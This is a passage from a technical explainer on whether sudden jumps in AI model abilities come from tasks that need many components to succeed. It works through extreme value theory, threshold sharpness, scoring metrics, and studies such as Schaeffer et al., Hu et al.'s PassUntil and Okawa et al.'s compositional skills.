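When each component follows a logistic curve, adding components sharpens the rise only slightly, and nearly all of the sharpening happens by the tenth component. A task with many components has its transition where each component is already very reliable, so the lower half of the component's curve no longer affects it. Near the top of that curve, the error is close to e^(−x), or 1/C, which is the scaling law with k = 1.

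### The largest of n thresholds

The same reasoning applies to any component curve. The transition happens when component error is around 1/n, and its width is the distance along the axis over which that error falls 22-fold. If this distance is the same whatever the starting error, the width stays constant as n grows. If the distance shrinks as components become more reliable, adding components sharpens the rise, and if it grows, adding components stretches the rise out.

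Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many random quantities, makes this precise. On each attempt, we can give every component a random threshold on the scale axis and say that it succeeds if the model's scale is above that threshold. The chance that a threshold lies below x is p(x), the component's success rate at scale x. The whole task succeeds if x is above the largest threshold, so p(x)^n is the distribution of the largest of n independent thresholds. *Scaling limits for the threshold window* (Ahlberg and Steif, 2014) uses the same construction for many kinds of success rules, with the probability p itself as the axis. The thresholds need not correspond to anything inside a model, though they would if each component were a skill that a model picks up at a random moment in training.

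*Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) traces the theory to Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and Gnedenko in 1943. If the distribution of the largest of n thresholds, suitably shifted and stretched, approaches a fixed shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. The upper tail of the component curve determines which one. One family is the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−x)), which is the scaling-law curve with k = 1 and a = 1. The largest of n Gumbel thresholds has the same distribution shifted by ln n, which is another form of the shift result.

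The table compares five component curves. In each, x is the logarithm of scale, measured from a convenient starting point.

| Component success as a function of x | Width, n = 1 | Width, n = 100 | Width, n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law, exp(−e^(−x)) | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Logistic | 4.39 | 3.10 | 3.08 |
| Cumulative normal curve | 2.56 | 1.07 | 0.61 |
| Straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 | 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.000002 |
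| 1 − 1/x, for x above 1 | 8.9 | 906 | 9.1 million |

The first two curves have exponential tails in x, meaning the error falls as a power of scale. Their widths don't shrink below 3.08.

The normal curve has a thinner tail, so its error falls faster than any power of scale. Lei and colleagues give the stretching factor for the largest of n normal draws as the square root of 2 ln n, which makes the transition width about 3.08/√(2 ln n). The rise therefore sharpens, but only slightly, since going from a hundred components to a million cuts the width by less than half. Its shape also settles slowly. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) quotes Fisher and Tippett's remark that the normal distribution approaches its limit with "extreme slowness". Lei and colleagues derive a formula for the largest gap between the true curve and its Gumbel limit, with leading term (ln ln n)²/(16e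 ln n), where e is the base of natural logarithms. This term is just under 0.012 for both a hundred components and a million.

The straight line is different because its components become perfect at a finite scale. Since p equals x on this line, the rise has the same width along both axes. If the error instead falls to zero as the mth power of the remaining distance to that scale, the width shrinks as n^(−1/m), so with m = 2 a hundred times as many components make the rise about ten times narrower. A component could become perfect in this way if a model at some point acquired an exact method, such as a correct procedure for carrying digits, and made no errors afterwards. Adding more such components would make the jump sharper even on a logarithmic axis.

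In the last row, each component's error is one over the logarithm of scale, so the components improve more slowly than any power law. The width then grows in proportion to n, and the composite task would show no recognizable jump.

Which row applies to a given task has to be determined empirically. Power-law scaling of the loss favours the first row, but the component errors that matter are those near 1/n. For a task with 100 components, this means measuring how quickly component error falls from about 2% to 0.1%. Component success rates between 50% and 90% help little, because the logistic and normal curves look much alike over that range.

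### What mathematicians mean by a sharp threshold

Mathematicians have a technical definition of a "sharp threshold", and needing every component does not meet it. The definition comes from the study of random structures, such as networks in which each possible link is present with probability p. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) surveys the field. It considers monotone properties, which adding elements can never destroy. As p rises from 0 to 1, so does the probability that such a property holds. The critical probability is the value of p at which the property holds half the time, and the scaling window is the increase in p that takes it from unlikely to likely. A threshold is sharp if the window becomes vanishingly small relative to the critical probability as the structure grows, and coarse otherwise.

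The definition suits cases where the critical probability is small or moderate. When a task needs all n components, the critical value of p is close to 1, and comparing the window with it makes almost any threshold look sharp. Working with the component error e, and asking when at least one failure becomes likely, is more informative. The critical error is about 0.69/n, and the window from 10% to 90% is about 2.2/n. Both shrink at the same rate, so the window stays about 3.2 times as wide as the critical error, and the threshold is coarse in terms of the error. Ahlberg and Steif treat the same case as the OR function, which switches on as soon as one of n inputs does. They find that n times the switching point approaches an exponential distribution as n grows, which gives the same formula, P ≈ exp(−ne).

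(Their own definition of a threshold is weaker, and asks only that the window shrink towards zero in absolute terms. By that definition the all-components rule has a threshold, so two papers can use the word for different things.)

By contrast, the rise becomes sharper as n grows under a majority rule, where a task succeeds if at least half of its components do. The number of successes typically differs from np by an amount of order √n, so the share of successes becomes more predictable. Ahlberg and Steif prove that the window is of order 1/√n, and that the same holds for any fixed required share strictly between 0 and 1. Under the majority rule, the critical probability stays at one half as the window shrinks, so the threshold is sharp.

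The contrast is large on the scale axis. The table uses their result for a task with 10,000 independent components that follow the scaling law with k = 1.

| Components that must succeed | Increase in scale from P = 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| At least half | 1.04-fold |
| At least 90% | 1.08-fold |
| At least 99% | 1.3-fold |
| All | 22-fold |

Allowing even 1% of the components to fail makes the transition far more abrupt and moves it to a much smaller scale. When the task tolerates 100 failures, success depends on a large count that varies little between attempts. If no failures are allowed, success depends on whether a few rare failures occur, and their number stays unpredictable even as components are added and their error falls. The figures for partial requirements depend heavily on the components failing independently. If components tended to fail together, the share that succeeded would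 vary between attempts no matter how many there were, and the transition would be wider.

According to Perkins, a threshold should generally be sharp unless a few elements, or the presence of some small substructure, essentially decide the outcome. In a task that needs every component, a single failed component is such a substructure. *Hypergraph Removal Lemmas via Robust Sharp Threshold Theorems* (2018) notes the other exception, that any rule depending on only a fixed number of elements has a coarse threshold. A task with thousands of components comes close to this if nearly all of them are trivial.

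By contrast, some narrowing along the p axis would occur under almost any symmetrical rule, not only one that requires every component. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) presents a theorem of Friedgut and Kalai about monotone events that treat all their elements alike. The probability of such an event goes from low to high within an interval of p whose width is at most of order 1/ln n. When success requires every component, the interval is narrower, with a width of order 1/n.

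Real tasks often mix these rules, and the mixtures can have unusual curves. Ahlberg and Steif mention a rule that requires a majority of n components and also one particular component. When n is large, success stays near zero until p reaches one half, jumps to about 50%, and then rises only as fast as the required component improves. They also analyse the "tribes" function, which divides the components into groups and succeeds if every component in at least one group succeeds. This resembles a problem with many possible solutions, each of which works only if it has no errors. With groups of a suitable size, slightly under log₂ n, the threshold is sharp, but the window shrinks only as 1/log₂ n. By their formula, it would be about 0.15 wide for a thousand components and 0.08 for a million. They prove that every probability distribution is the limiting shape of some sequence of monotone rules,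 so we can't infer the curve's shape from the number of components without knowing how the task combines them.

### When components improve at different rates

So far we have assumed that all components improve at the same rate. Hu and colleagues instead let each step of a task follow the scaling law with its own exponent. Their Theorem 2 states that the whole task then shows sub-scaling-law growth, meaning that its curve on the log(−log P) plot flattens as models get bigger.

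The proof is short. Let component i have loss L_i = a_i × C^(−k_i), so that it succeeds with probability exp(−L_i), and let t = ln C. Multiplying probabilities adds losses, so the height of the curve is

F = ln(L_1 + L_2 + … + L_n)

Each L_i shrinks at the relative rate k_i as t increases. Differentiating once gives

dF/dt = −(Σ k_i L_i) / (Σ L_i)

The speed of improvement is therefore an average of the components' exponents, in which each component counts in proportion to its current share of the total loss. Differentiating again gives

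d²F/dt² = [(Σ k_i² L_i)(Σ L_i) − (Σ k_i L_i)²] / (Σ L_i)²

This is the variance of the exponents under the same weights, and a variance cannot be negative. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second derivative is zero only if all the exponents are equal, in which case the curve is the straight line from before. Otherwise the curve bends, and the average speed falls.

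The curve bends this way because components that improve quickly make up a shrinking share of the total loss, and those that improve slowly make up a growing one. Eventually the slowest component accounts for nearly all of the remaining failures, and the whole task improves at its rate. As Hu and colleagues put it, the easy steps boost growth at first and the most difficult ones eventually limit it.

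Consider a task with a fast part, whose loss is 100/C, and a slow part, whose loss is 1/C^0.25.

| Scale C | Loss of fast part | Loss of slow part | Whole-task success | Current exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.003% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.32 | 27% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 76% | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 94% | 0.26 |

Extrapolating in a straight line from the exponent measured at C = 10 would give a success rate of 98.6% at C = 10,000, where the true rate is 90%. Success rises from 10% to 90% as scale increases by a factor of about 220. In general, this factor lies between the values of 21.9^(1/k) for the fastest and slowest components, so a mixture of rates can never have a narrower transition than its fastest component would have alone.

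Hu and colleagues use the theorem to reject multi-step reasoning as the cause of the accelerated curves they find on some tasks. The argument is sound if the steps are independent and obey the scaling law. But if the individual steps accelerate, the composite task can also accelerate, since with n identical components the plot shows the component's own curve, raised by ln n. Multi-step tasks can also still look sudden on an ordinary plot. In the example, success rises from 0.003% to 27% with a tenfold increase in scale.

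They propose instead that a model may contain several "circuits", or internal methods, for the same task. Their Theorem 3 assumes that the model's success rate is that of its best circuit. On the log(−log P) plot, each circuit is a straight line, and the model follows whichever line is lowest. As scale grows, it moves from flatter lines to steeper ones, so the curve is concave. For example, if one circuit has loss 3/C^0.1 and another has loss 100/C, success rises from 9% at C = 10 to 13% at C = 49, where the second circuit overtakes the first, and then climbs to 90% with a further twentyfold increase in scale. In this framework, the curve accelerates because the model has more than one way to succeed, while requiring several components to succeed together can only slow the curve down or leave it straight.

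## Do the sudden jumps reported in AI models come from tasks with many components?

Some of the reported jumps do come from tasks with many components. The best-documented case is GPT-3's arithmetic, where requiring every digit to be right turns a gradual improvement into a jump. But the largest group of reported jumps comes from multiple-choice tests, where a right answer is a single selection. A few jumps also remain when the scoring gives partial credit.

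### GPT-3's arithmetic under two scoring rules

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to outside users in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They then scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one.

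On problems with four- or five-digit answers, performance jumped as model size increased when scored by exact match, but improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance. The outputs were identical, so the difference came entirely from the scoring.

In the product model, both scores depend on the expected number of wrong tokens. In the opening example, the ten-digit sum, that number falls steadily across the four models (5, 3.5, 2, 0.5), while exact match stays low and then jumps to 60%.

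Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted that, as answers got longer, exact-match accuracy would fall geometrically with each added token and edit distance would grow roughly in proportion to length. Both predictions held approximately. This part of the experiment bears most directly on the number of components, but it isn't a clean test because the formula gives every token the same error rate, which they concede is "empirically false". In multiplication, for instance, the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while the middle digits depend on several partial products and carries.

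The experiment also used only four models, so the gaps between sizes are large. The two largest models differ 26-fold in size, and the smooth edit-distance curve between them is just a line joining two points. The experiment shows that scoring by exact match can create a jump, but digit accuracy could still have risen abruptly between those two sizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues first claimed, in their preprint, that researchers' choice of metric creates emergent abilities. In the published version, their main claim is more cautious: the choice of metric can explain the observations without any fundamental change in the models. The experiments support the published claim better.

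### Scores of zero that are not zero

Schaeffer and colleagues say apparent jumps also occur because many tests are too small to detect low success rates. The scoring rule makes a weak model's success rate tiny, so the model usually scores zero on a small test. A model that succeeds 0.01% of the time has a 99% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 items, the same score as a model that never succeeds. The test would need about 30,000 items to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success.

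We can therefore infer little about the components from a score of zero. If a model gets none of 100 ten-digit sums right, its true success rate could still be about 3% (the usual 95% upper limit). In the product model, that corresponds to a digit accuracy of 70%. The same 100 answers contain 1,000 digits, which is enough to measure digit accuracy to within about 3 percentage points if the errors are independent.

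When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, all four GPT-3 models scored above chance on both arithmetic tasks, and exact match improved smoothly from one model to the next.

Partial credit changes the quantity being measured, while a larger test keeps exact match and measures it more precisely. With a larger test, the curve on an ordinary plot is as steep as before, but the part that looked flat has a measurable slope. A forecaster can extrapolate from that slope but not from a row of zeros.

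### Jumps on multiple-choice tests

The outputs of most other model families were not public, so Schaeffer and colleagues mainly analysed published scores for BIG-bench. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible jumps by the breakthroughness formula. In Jason Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, jumps appeared under only four metrics, and two of these, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps.

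This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used each metric. If they had scored nearly every task with these two metrics, nearly every jump would have appeared under them regardless of its cause. The rescoring of Google's LaMDA models is better evidence. On tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives to the right option.

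Schaeffer and colleagues add that some curves will look like jumps by chance, because BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million. The factors they list (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to only 88,000, but that is still enough for some curves to look like jumps by chance.

Multiple-choice grade produces jumps without multiplying probabilities, so one component is enough. It gives a 1 if the right option has the highest probability and a 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 49% scores 0 and a model that gives it 51% scores 1, while the Brier score only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this mechanism, which also applies in the example of the athlete's hurdle, as the chance that a continuous score exceeds a fixed threshold. How steeply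 the average grade rises depends on how many questions are close to their thresholds at the same model size.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that jumps are most common under the multiple-choice grade metric and aren't confined to tasks with several steps. Their argument about metrics is therefore broader than the product model, and much of their evidence doesn't show whether many components cause jumps.

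### Making jumps in image models

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of sudden jumps in image models, so they tried to produce some. They trained versions of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, to classify handwritten digits. The share of images it classified correctly rose along an ordinary S-shaped curve as they added parameters. They then counted a success only if the network classified every image in a group correctly, using groups of up to 10 images. The new curve resembled a published jump from BIG-bench, especially when they plotted only a few model sizes. A similar rule, with groups of up to five images, produced an apparent jump in transformers (the type of network behind language models) that classified handwritten characters.

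A threshold produced another jump. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, made steadily smaller errors as it grew, but the share of images with an error below the threshold rose sharply.

The all-K-right tests change the number of components without changing how hard each one is, which the arithmetic tests could not do. But the images in each group are independent test items, so a network with accuracy p must get all K right with probability p^K. The experiment shows that this formula can produce curves like the published ones when applied to real networks, but not that the steps of a proof or the lines of a program succeed independently.

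### Measuring success rates of 1 in 100,000

Hu and colleagues keep exact success as their measure but estimate it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until a fixed number of answers pass, usually one or two. They then estimate the success rate by dividing the number of passes by the number of attempts. They cap attempts at 100,000, so the method can detect rates of around 1 in 100,000 on a single question.

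Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in one reference answer would understate the model's chance of success. A question may have several right answers, and a model can write the same answer with different tokens ("123" can be one token, two or three).

Stopping after a single pass makes the estimate too high on average, even though it is the most likely value given the data. If the true rate is 0.01%, the estimates average about 0.09%. Forecasts and measurements share this bias, so it should at least partly cancel when Hu and colleagues compare the two.

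They trained two series of models with 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted the scaling law to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the 2.4-billion-parameter model's success rate on three tasks. In HumanEval, the model writes short programs. In Date Understanding, it answers questions about dates. In Emoji Movie, a standard example of an emergent ability, it names the film that a string of emoji represents.

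| Task and training data | Measured success | Forecast from separate fits to each question | Forecast from the average over questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 5.987% | 6.550% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 4.402% | 5.191% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.352% | 0.377% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.311% | 0.238% |

The first forecast is very close, but it is the best of the four. The same method's forecast for Emoji Movie was 19% too high. The forecasts also extended only 1.6 times beyond the largest model in the fit, and for the hardest questions they relied on the loss as well as on counted successes.

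Even so, all three tasks lay close to a straight line on the log(−log P) plot, including one that researchers had cited as a sudden jump. A test with 100 questions would have missed this trend, because a model with a success rate of 0.26% would get every question wrong about three times out of four.

### Tasks that speed up

The straight line did not fit another group of tasks. In BIG-bench's eight "unnatural in-context learning" tasks, a model sees a few examples of an unusual pattern and has to continue it. On five of the eight, success rose faster than the scaling law predicted as the models grew. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so Hu and colleagues left those tasks for future work.

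Since their theorem rules out independent steps that each follow the scaling law, Hu and colleagues attribute the acceleration to competing circuits. To test this, they fitted a blend of two circuits to the measurements, and it fit better than a single straight line. But the blend has four adjustable numbers and the line has two, so it should fit better. Hu and colleagues call their own validation "superficial" and say that nobody knows whether the circuits exist.

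Differences in difficulty between questions could also explain the acceleration. The theorem applies to a single question, but each measured curve averages over 20. Suppose half the questions have a loss of 1/C at scale C and the other half have a loss of 100/C. Each question then follows the scaling law exactly, with an exponent of 1. Average success is 45% at C = 10, 68% at C = 100 and 95% at C = 1,000. On the log(−log P) plot, the exponent for the average is 0.31 over the first tenfold increase and 0.90 over the second, so the average curve accelerates even though the curves for individual questions don't. Hu and colleagues fitted averages because they expected the questions within each task to be about equally hard. If the questions vary enough in difficulty, independent steps might be enough to explain the acceleration.

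### Does the choice of metric settle the matter?

Most critics of the mirage argument accept its arithmetic but disagree about what follows from it. Wei points out that people need the exact answer, which is a good reason to care about the jump but doesn't show that it was unpredictable.

Hu and colleagues object that a smoother metric doesn't explain the jump in exact match. For example, we can't work out a model's accuracy on a task from a loss of 1.0 until someone has measured how loss and accuracy are related. The product model largely answers this objection for arithmetic, because it computes exact match from digit accuracy. It can't do so when nobody knows what the components are or how much their errors depend on each other.

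Boaz Barak argues in a Windows on Theory post that even if we could predict a model's loss precisely, we might not know which tasks it would solve that a model with a tenth of the training compute could not. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable until someone can say in advance which metrics will show a jump.

PassUntil partly avoids this problem by extrapolating whole-task success directly, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the components. But the method requires small models to succeed occasionally, and in three of the eight in-context tasks some small models never did.

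A different objection is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic told Quanta that models still improve in jumps on one-step predictions and under continuous metrics. Berti and colleagues list four BIG-bench tasks that jumped even with partial credit: modular arithmetic, periodic elements, translation between French and English, and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet. These cases count against the claim that scoring explains every jump, but how strongly depends on the partial-credit score, since such scores can also change sharply. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, ROUGE-L-Sum, which rewards overlap with reference texts, fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

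*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a 2024 finding by Du and colleagues that performance rises sharply when pre-training loss (the model's loss on its general training text) reaches a "tipping point", and that the jump remains under continuous metrics. This finding relates performance to loss instead of model size or compute, so it doesn't show how quickly performance rises with scale. It does suggest that some abilities improve abruptly relative to general prediction, however researchers score them.

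*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Its counterexamples include abrupt changes in continuous measures during single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) claims to find such changes in several continuous statistics at once, including word length and vocabulary. But a jump during training is different from a jump with scale. Each model could learn a skill suddenly during training while the final scores of successively larger models rose smoothly.

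### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained was small even in 2023. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used models with up to 17 billion parameters and 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They fitted the formula

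−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. This is the same curve that the product model gives under a scaling law, with A in place of n × a.

They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. A more flexible formula, which lets the curve bend once, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so allowing for a bend gave no overall advantage. The simple formula's largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems graded only on the final answer. The formula with a bend was off by 8.1 points there. On HumanEval, the simple formula was off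 by 1.7 points.

These results are evidence against the idea that benchmark accuracy is generally unpredictable, but they can't confirm that accuracy is a product of many components. The constant A doesn't show how many components a task has, and the formula also fits multiple-choice benchmarks where the model only has to select one option.

The fits also leave out the part of the curve where a jump would begin. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs with accuracy less than 5 percentage points above chance because those scores were noisy. They found that extrapolation became reliable only above a compute threshold, which differed between tasks. They also warn that performance on composite tasks can still look step-like.

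Another of their measurements suggests that problems vary widely in difficulty. They let models make k attempts at each coding problem and counted it as solved if any attempt passed. As k grew, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of k. If every problem had the same chance of success on each independent attempt, this quantity would eventually fall exponentially, which is much faster. A wide spread in difficulty would explain the slower fall and could also produce the acceleration that Hu and colleagues found on other tasks.

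### Models of the same size that end up different

Most scaling plots show one training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models fell into two clusters depending on the random seed, so the researchers checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters.

The researchers used the highest loss on any single token of the answer as a continuous counterpart to exact match. One bad token is enough to make an exact match fail, and it also raises this score, but without a threshold. At model sizes where exact-match scores formed two clusters, the continuous scores did too. Compounding can't explain the clusters in the continuous scores, because it can turn a small difference in token accuracy into a large difference in exact match but doesn't change the losses on individual tokens.

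Some of the abruptness did depend on size. No run learned to handle longer sums when the model had fewer than three layers or only one attention head per layer. Attention heads are parallel units that let a network combine information from different positions. Some runs were highly successful as soon as models passed this minimum, but success became typical only at larger sizes. A plot of one typical run per size would therefore have shown the jump well above the size at which models could first learn the skill.

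To test language models, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Training large models from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they reset the upper layers of existing Qwen2.5 models and trained 80 copies on news text mixed with exam questions. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, the results depended on the share of exam questions:

- at 5%, most copies scored close to zero
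- at 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing
- above 20%, every copy scored around or above that level.

With the 10% mixture, every copy of the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above chance. The smaller model's results also formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy.

The copies that scored near zero had failed to answer in the required format. We can treat the exam as a composite task with two components, giving a valid answer and choosing the right one. The jump then comes from the first component, which a given copy either has or lacks. The score on a composite task can jump this way with n = 2, without many small improvements compounding.

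### Changing only the number of steps

The most direct test would lengthen a task without making any step harder, then compare the curves across model sizes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues come close to this test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They give a model a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The experimenters supply both the knowledge and the plan, so a longer task only requires more of the same work.

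One study tested four Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first step, so a one-step test would show almost no benefit from going beyond the second-smallest model. On longer tasks, the larger models did much better than the smaller ones. The product model predicts this, since adding components moves the rise in success to larger models.

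However, a constant p doesn't explain the size of the drop. The best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 steps. A constant step accuracy would have to be about 95% or lower to produce this, but accuracy on the first step was near-perfect. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the context contained their earlier ones. Component success therefore fell even though the steps were equally difficult. The puzzles Pushkin and Abbé used have a different problem, because a longer puzzle can contain new moves that are much harder than the rest.

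The experiment also can't show whether the rise becomes narrower as steps are added. Each model family has at most four sizes, which Sinha and colleagues considered too few to fit a scaling law. Measuring the width of the rise would require many more model sizes, with success rates ranging from below 10% to above 90% at each task length.

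## What happens when the components are skills that a model has to learn?

In the ten-digit sum, each component was a digit, and p was the chance of getting that digit right in one attempt. A component can also be a skill that a network lacks when training starts, such as drawing an object in a requested colour. A task that needs n skills becomes possible once the network has acquired all n, and the natural horizontal axis for a plot is the number of training steps.

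The meaning of P also changes. If a network either has a skill or lacks it, P is the share of training runs in which the network has learned all n skills by a given time, or the share of many similar n-skill tasks that one network can do. P is still found by multiplying, but the curve now shows when learning happens.

### Learning to draw a small blue triangle

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained diffusion models on pictures of simple shapes. These models generate images by gradually removing noise. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training set covered only four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. The researchers then asked the models to generate the other four. They call the number of properties in which two combinations differ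 their concept distance. The small red triangle is at distance 1 from the nearest training combination, and the small blue triangle is at distance 2.

The models learned the training combinations first, then those at distance 1, and finally the one at distance 2. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the colours stayed heavily biased towards red until about the tenth. Blue appeared at distance 1 around the 20th epoch and in the small blue triangle around the 40th. The learning order also followed distance when background colour was included as a fourth property. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the order followed distance only partly, and the models learned one distance-1 combination before the training combinations.

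Okawa and colleagues measured accuracy on the small blue triangle with three classifiers, one per property, and multiplied the probabilities that the classifiers assigned to the requested values. This accuracy rose suddenly, while an additive score, which credits each property separately, rose smoothly. They conclude that multiplication causes the sudden rise.

The curves for the separate properties suggest that multiplication played a smaller part. The models learned colour last, so late in training the product mostly followed colour accuracy. Suppose shape and size are already at 100% while colour goes from 0% to 100%. The average then rises from 67% to 100% and the product from 0% to 100%. Multiplying hides the earlier progress on shape and size, but it doesn't make the product rise any more steeply than colour accuracy.

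The experiment also can't test whether whole-task success equals the product of the component success rates, because the researchers defined accuracy as that product. They could have tested this by comparing the share of images with all three properties right to the product of the three separate success rates.

### Does a longer list of skills make learning sharper?

Okawa and colleagues also offer a toy model. At each step, the network has a small fixed chance r of picking up any skill it still lacks. It learns the skills independently and never forgets them. By time t it has a given skill with probability close to 1 − e^(−rt), and all n skills with probability

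P = (1 − e^(−rt))^n

They write that the learning dynamics become "much sharper" as the number of skills grows. We can check this by solving for the time at which P reaches a given level, which is t = −ln(1 − P^(1/n))/r. The times below are in multiples of 1/r, the average time to learn one skill.

| Skills n | Time when P = 10% | P = 50% | P = 90% | Transition width | 90% time divided by 10% time |
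|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 22 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 2.70 | 4.56 | 2.98 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3.78 | 4.98 | 6.86 | 3.07 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.07 | 7.27 | 9.16 | 3.08 | 1.5 |

On an ordinary time axis, adding skills makes the rise more gradual. The transition width grows from 2.2/r for one skill to about 3.1/r for many, and the steepest slope falls from r to about 0.37r. The delay changes most. It grows as ln n, so ten times as many skills add about 2.3/r to the waiting time.

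On a logarithmic time axis, the rise does become sharper. The wait before the rise gets longer while the rise takes about as long as before, so the rise takes up a smaller share of the total time. This is the extreme-value rule again, with an error that falls exponentially over time.

Within one training run, compute is proportional to training time if model size stays fixed, so a plot against the logarithm of compute would show the sharpening. Most plots of emergent abilities instead compare finished models of different sizes. The toy model's sharpening would appear in those plots only if the chance that a model lacks a skill falls faster than any power of its size.

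Okawa and colleagues also predict an "explosion of capabilities" in a network that trains for long enough, because learning time grows slowly with the number of skills a task needs. A task with 1,000 skills takes only 2.7 times as long as one with ten to reach a 50% chance of being learned. The number of possible tasks grows much faster, since ten skills can be combined in 1,023 ways and twenty in more than a million. An observer could therefore see many new abilities appear in a short time, even though no single ability appears more abruptly than before.

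### Groups of skills in ordinary text

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from prediction loss instead of learning times. They treat language as a large collection of short texts, each requiring several skills to understand. A "skill graph" links each text to the skills it needs. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on comprehension questions about texts that need that skill, and its competence on a group of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that need all of them.

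The central assumption is that each text draws its skills at random. Suppose a model fails on 10% of texts. If texts didn't mix skills, all the failures could be on texts that need the same few skills, and the model could be useless at those skills. With random mixing, each skill is spread over so many texts that a small set of failures can include most of the texts for at most a few skills. The theorems guarantee results such as "at least 80% of skills have errors in at most 16% of their texts", whichever texts the model fails on.

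Their Corollary 13 extends the guarantee from single skills to groups of skills. Excess loss is the part of a model's prediction loss that comes from its own mistakes rather than from the unpredictability of language. A model with excess loss d/n has the same guarantee for groups of n skills as a model with excess loss d has for single skills.

The proof joins short texts into long ones, n at a time. A long text contains a mistake if any of its parts does, so it is up to n times as likely to contain one as a short text. Cutting the loss by a factor of n offsets this increase. Each long text also needs n times as many skills, and sorting these into groups of n gives as many groups as a short text has single skills. The original calculation then applies with groups in place of skills.

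Arora and Goyal assume for simplicity that a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss. After a tenfold increase, pairs of skills then reach the level that single skills had before it. Groups of four reach that level after a hundredfold increase, and groups of eight after a thousandfold increase. With scale on a logarithmic axis, the curve for each group size is therefore the curve for single skills moved to the right, as in the product model when component loss falls as scale to the power −0.3.

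The guarantee is only a lower bound, so real models could do better and their curves could have a different shape. But the theory gives no reason to expect sharper curves for larger groups, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" for most tasks.

### Tests that ask for several skills at once

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test. They drew k skills at random from a list of 101 and a topic from a list of 100, then asked a model to write a few sentences about the topic that used all k skills. In one example, the model had to write two sentences about sewing with a metaphor, a red herring and a modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; so Q"). Most chatbots of the time already struggled at k = 3, while GPT-4 still did reasonably well at k = 5. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers at k = 5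 combined skills and a topic that had never appeared together in its training data.

Those models are now several generations old. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of compounding, because fitting five skills into a few sentences makes each one harder to include. A lower score at a higher k can come from more components or from lower success on each of them.

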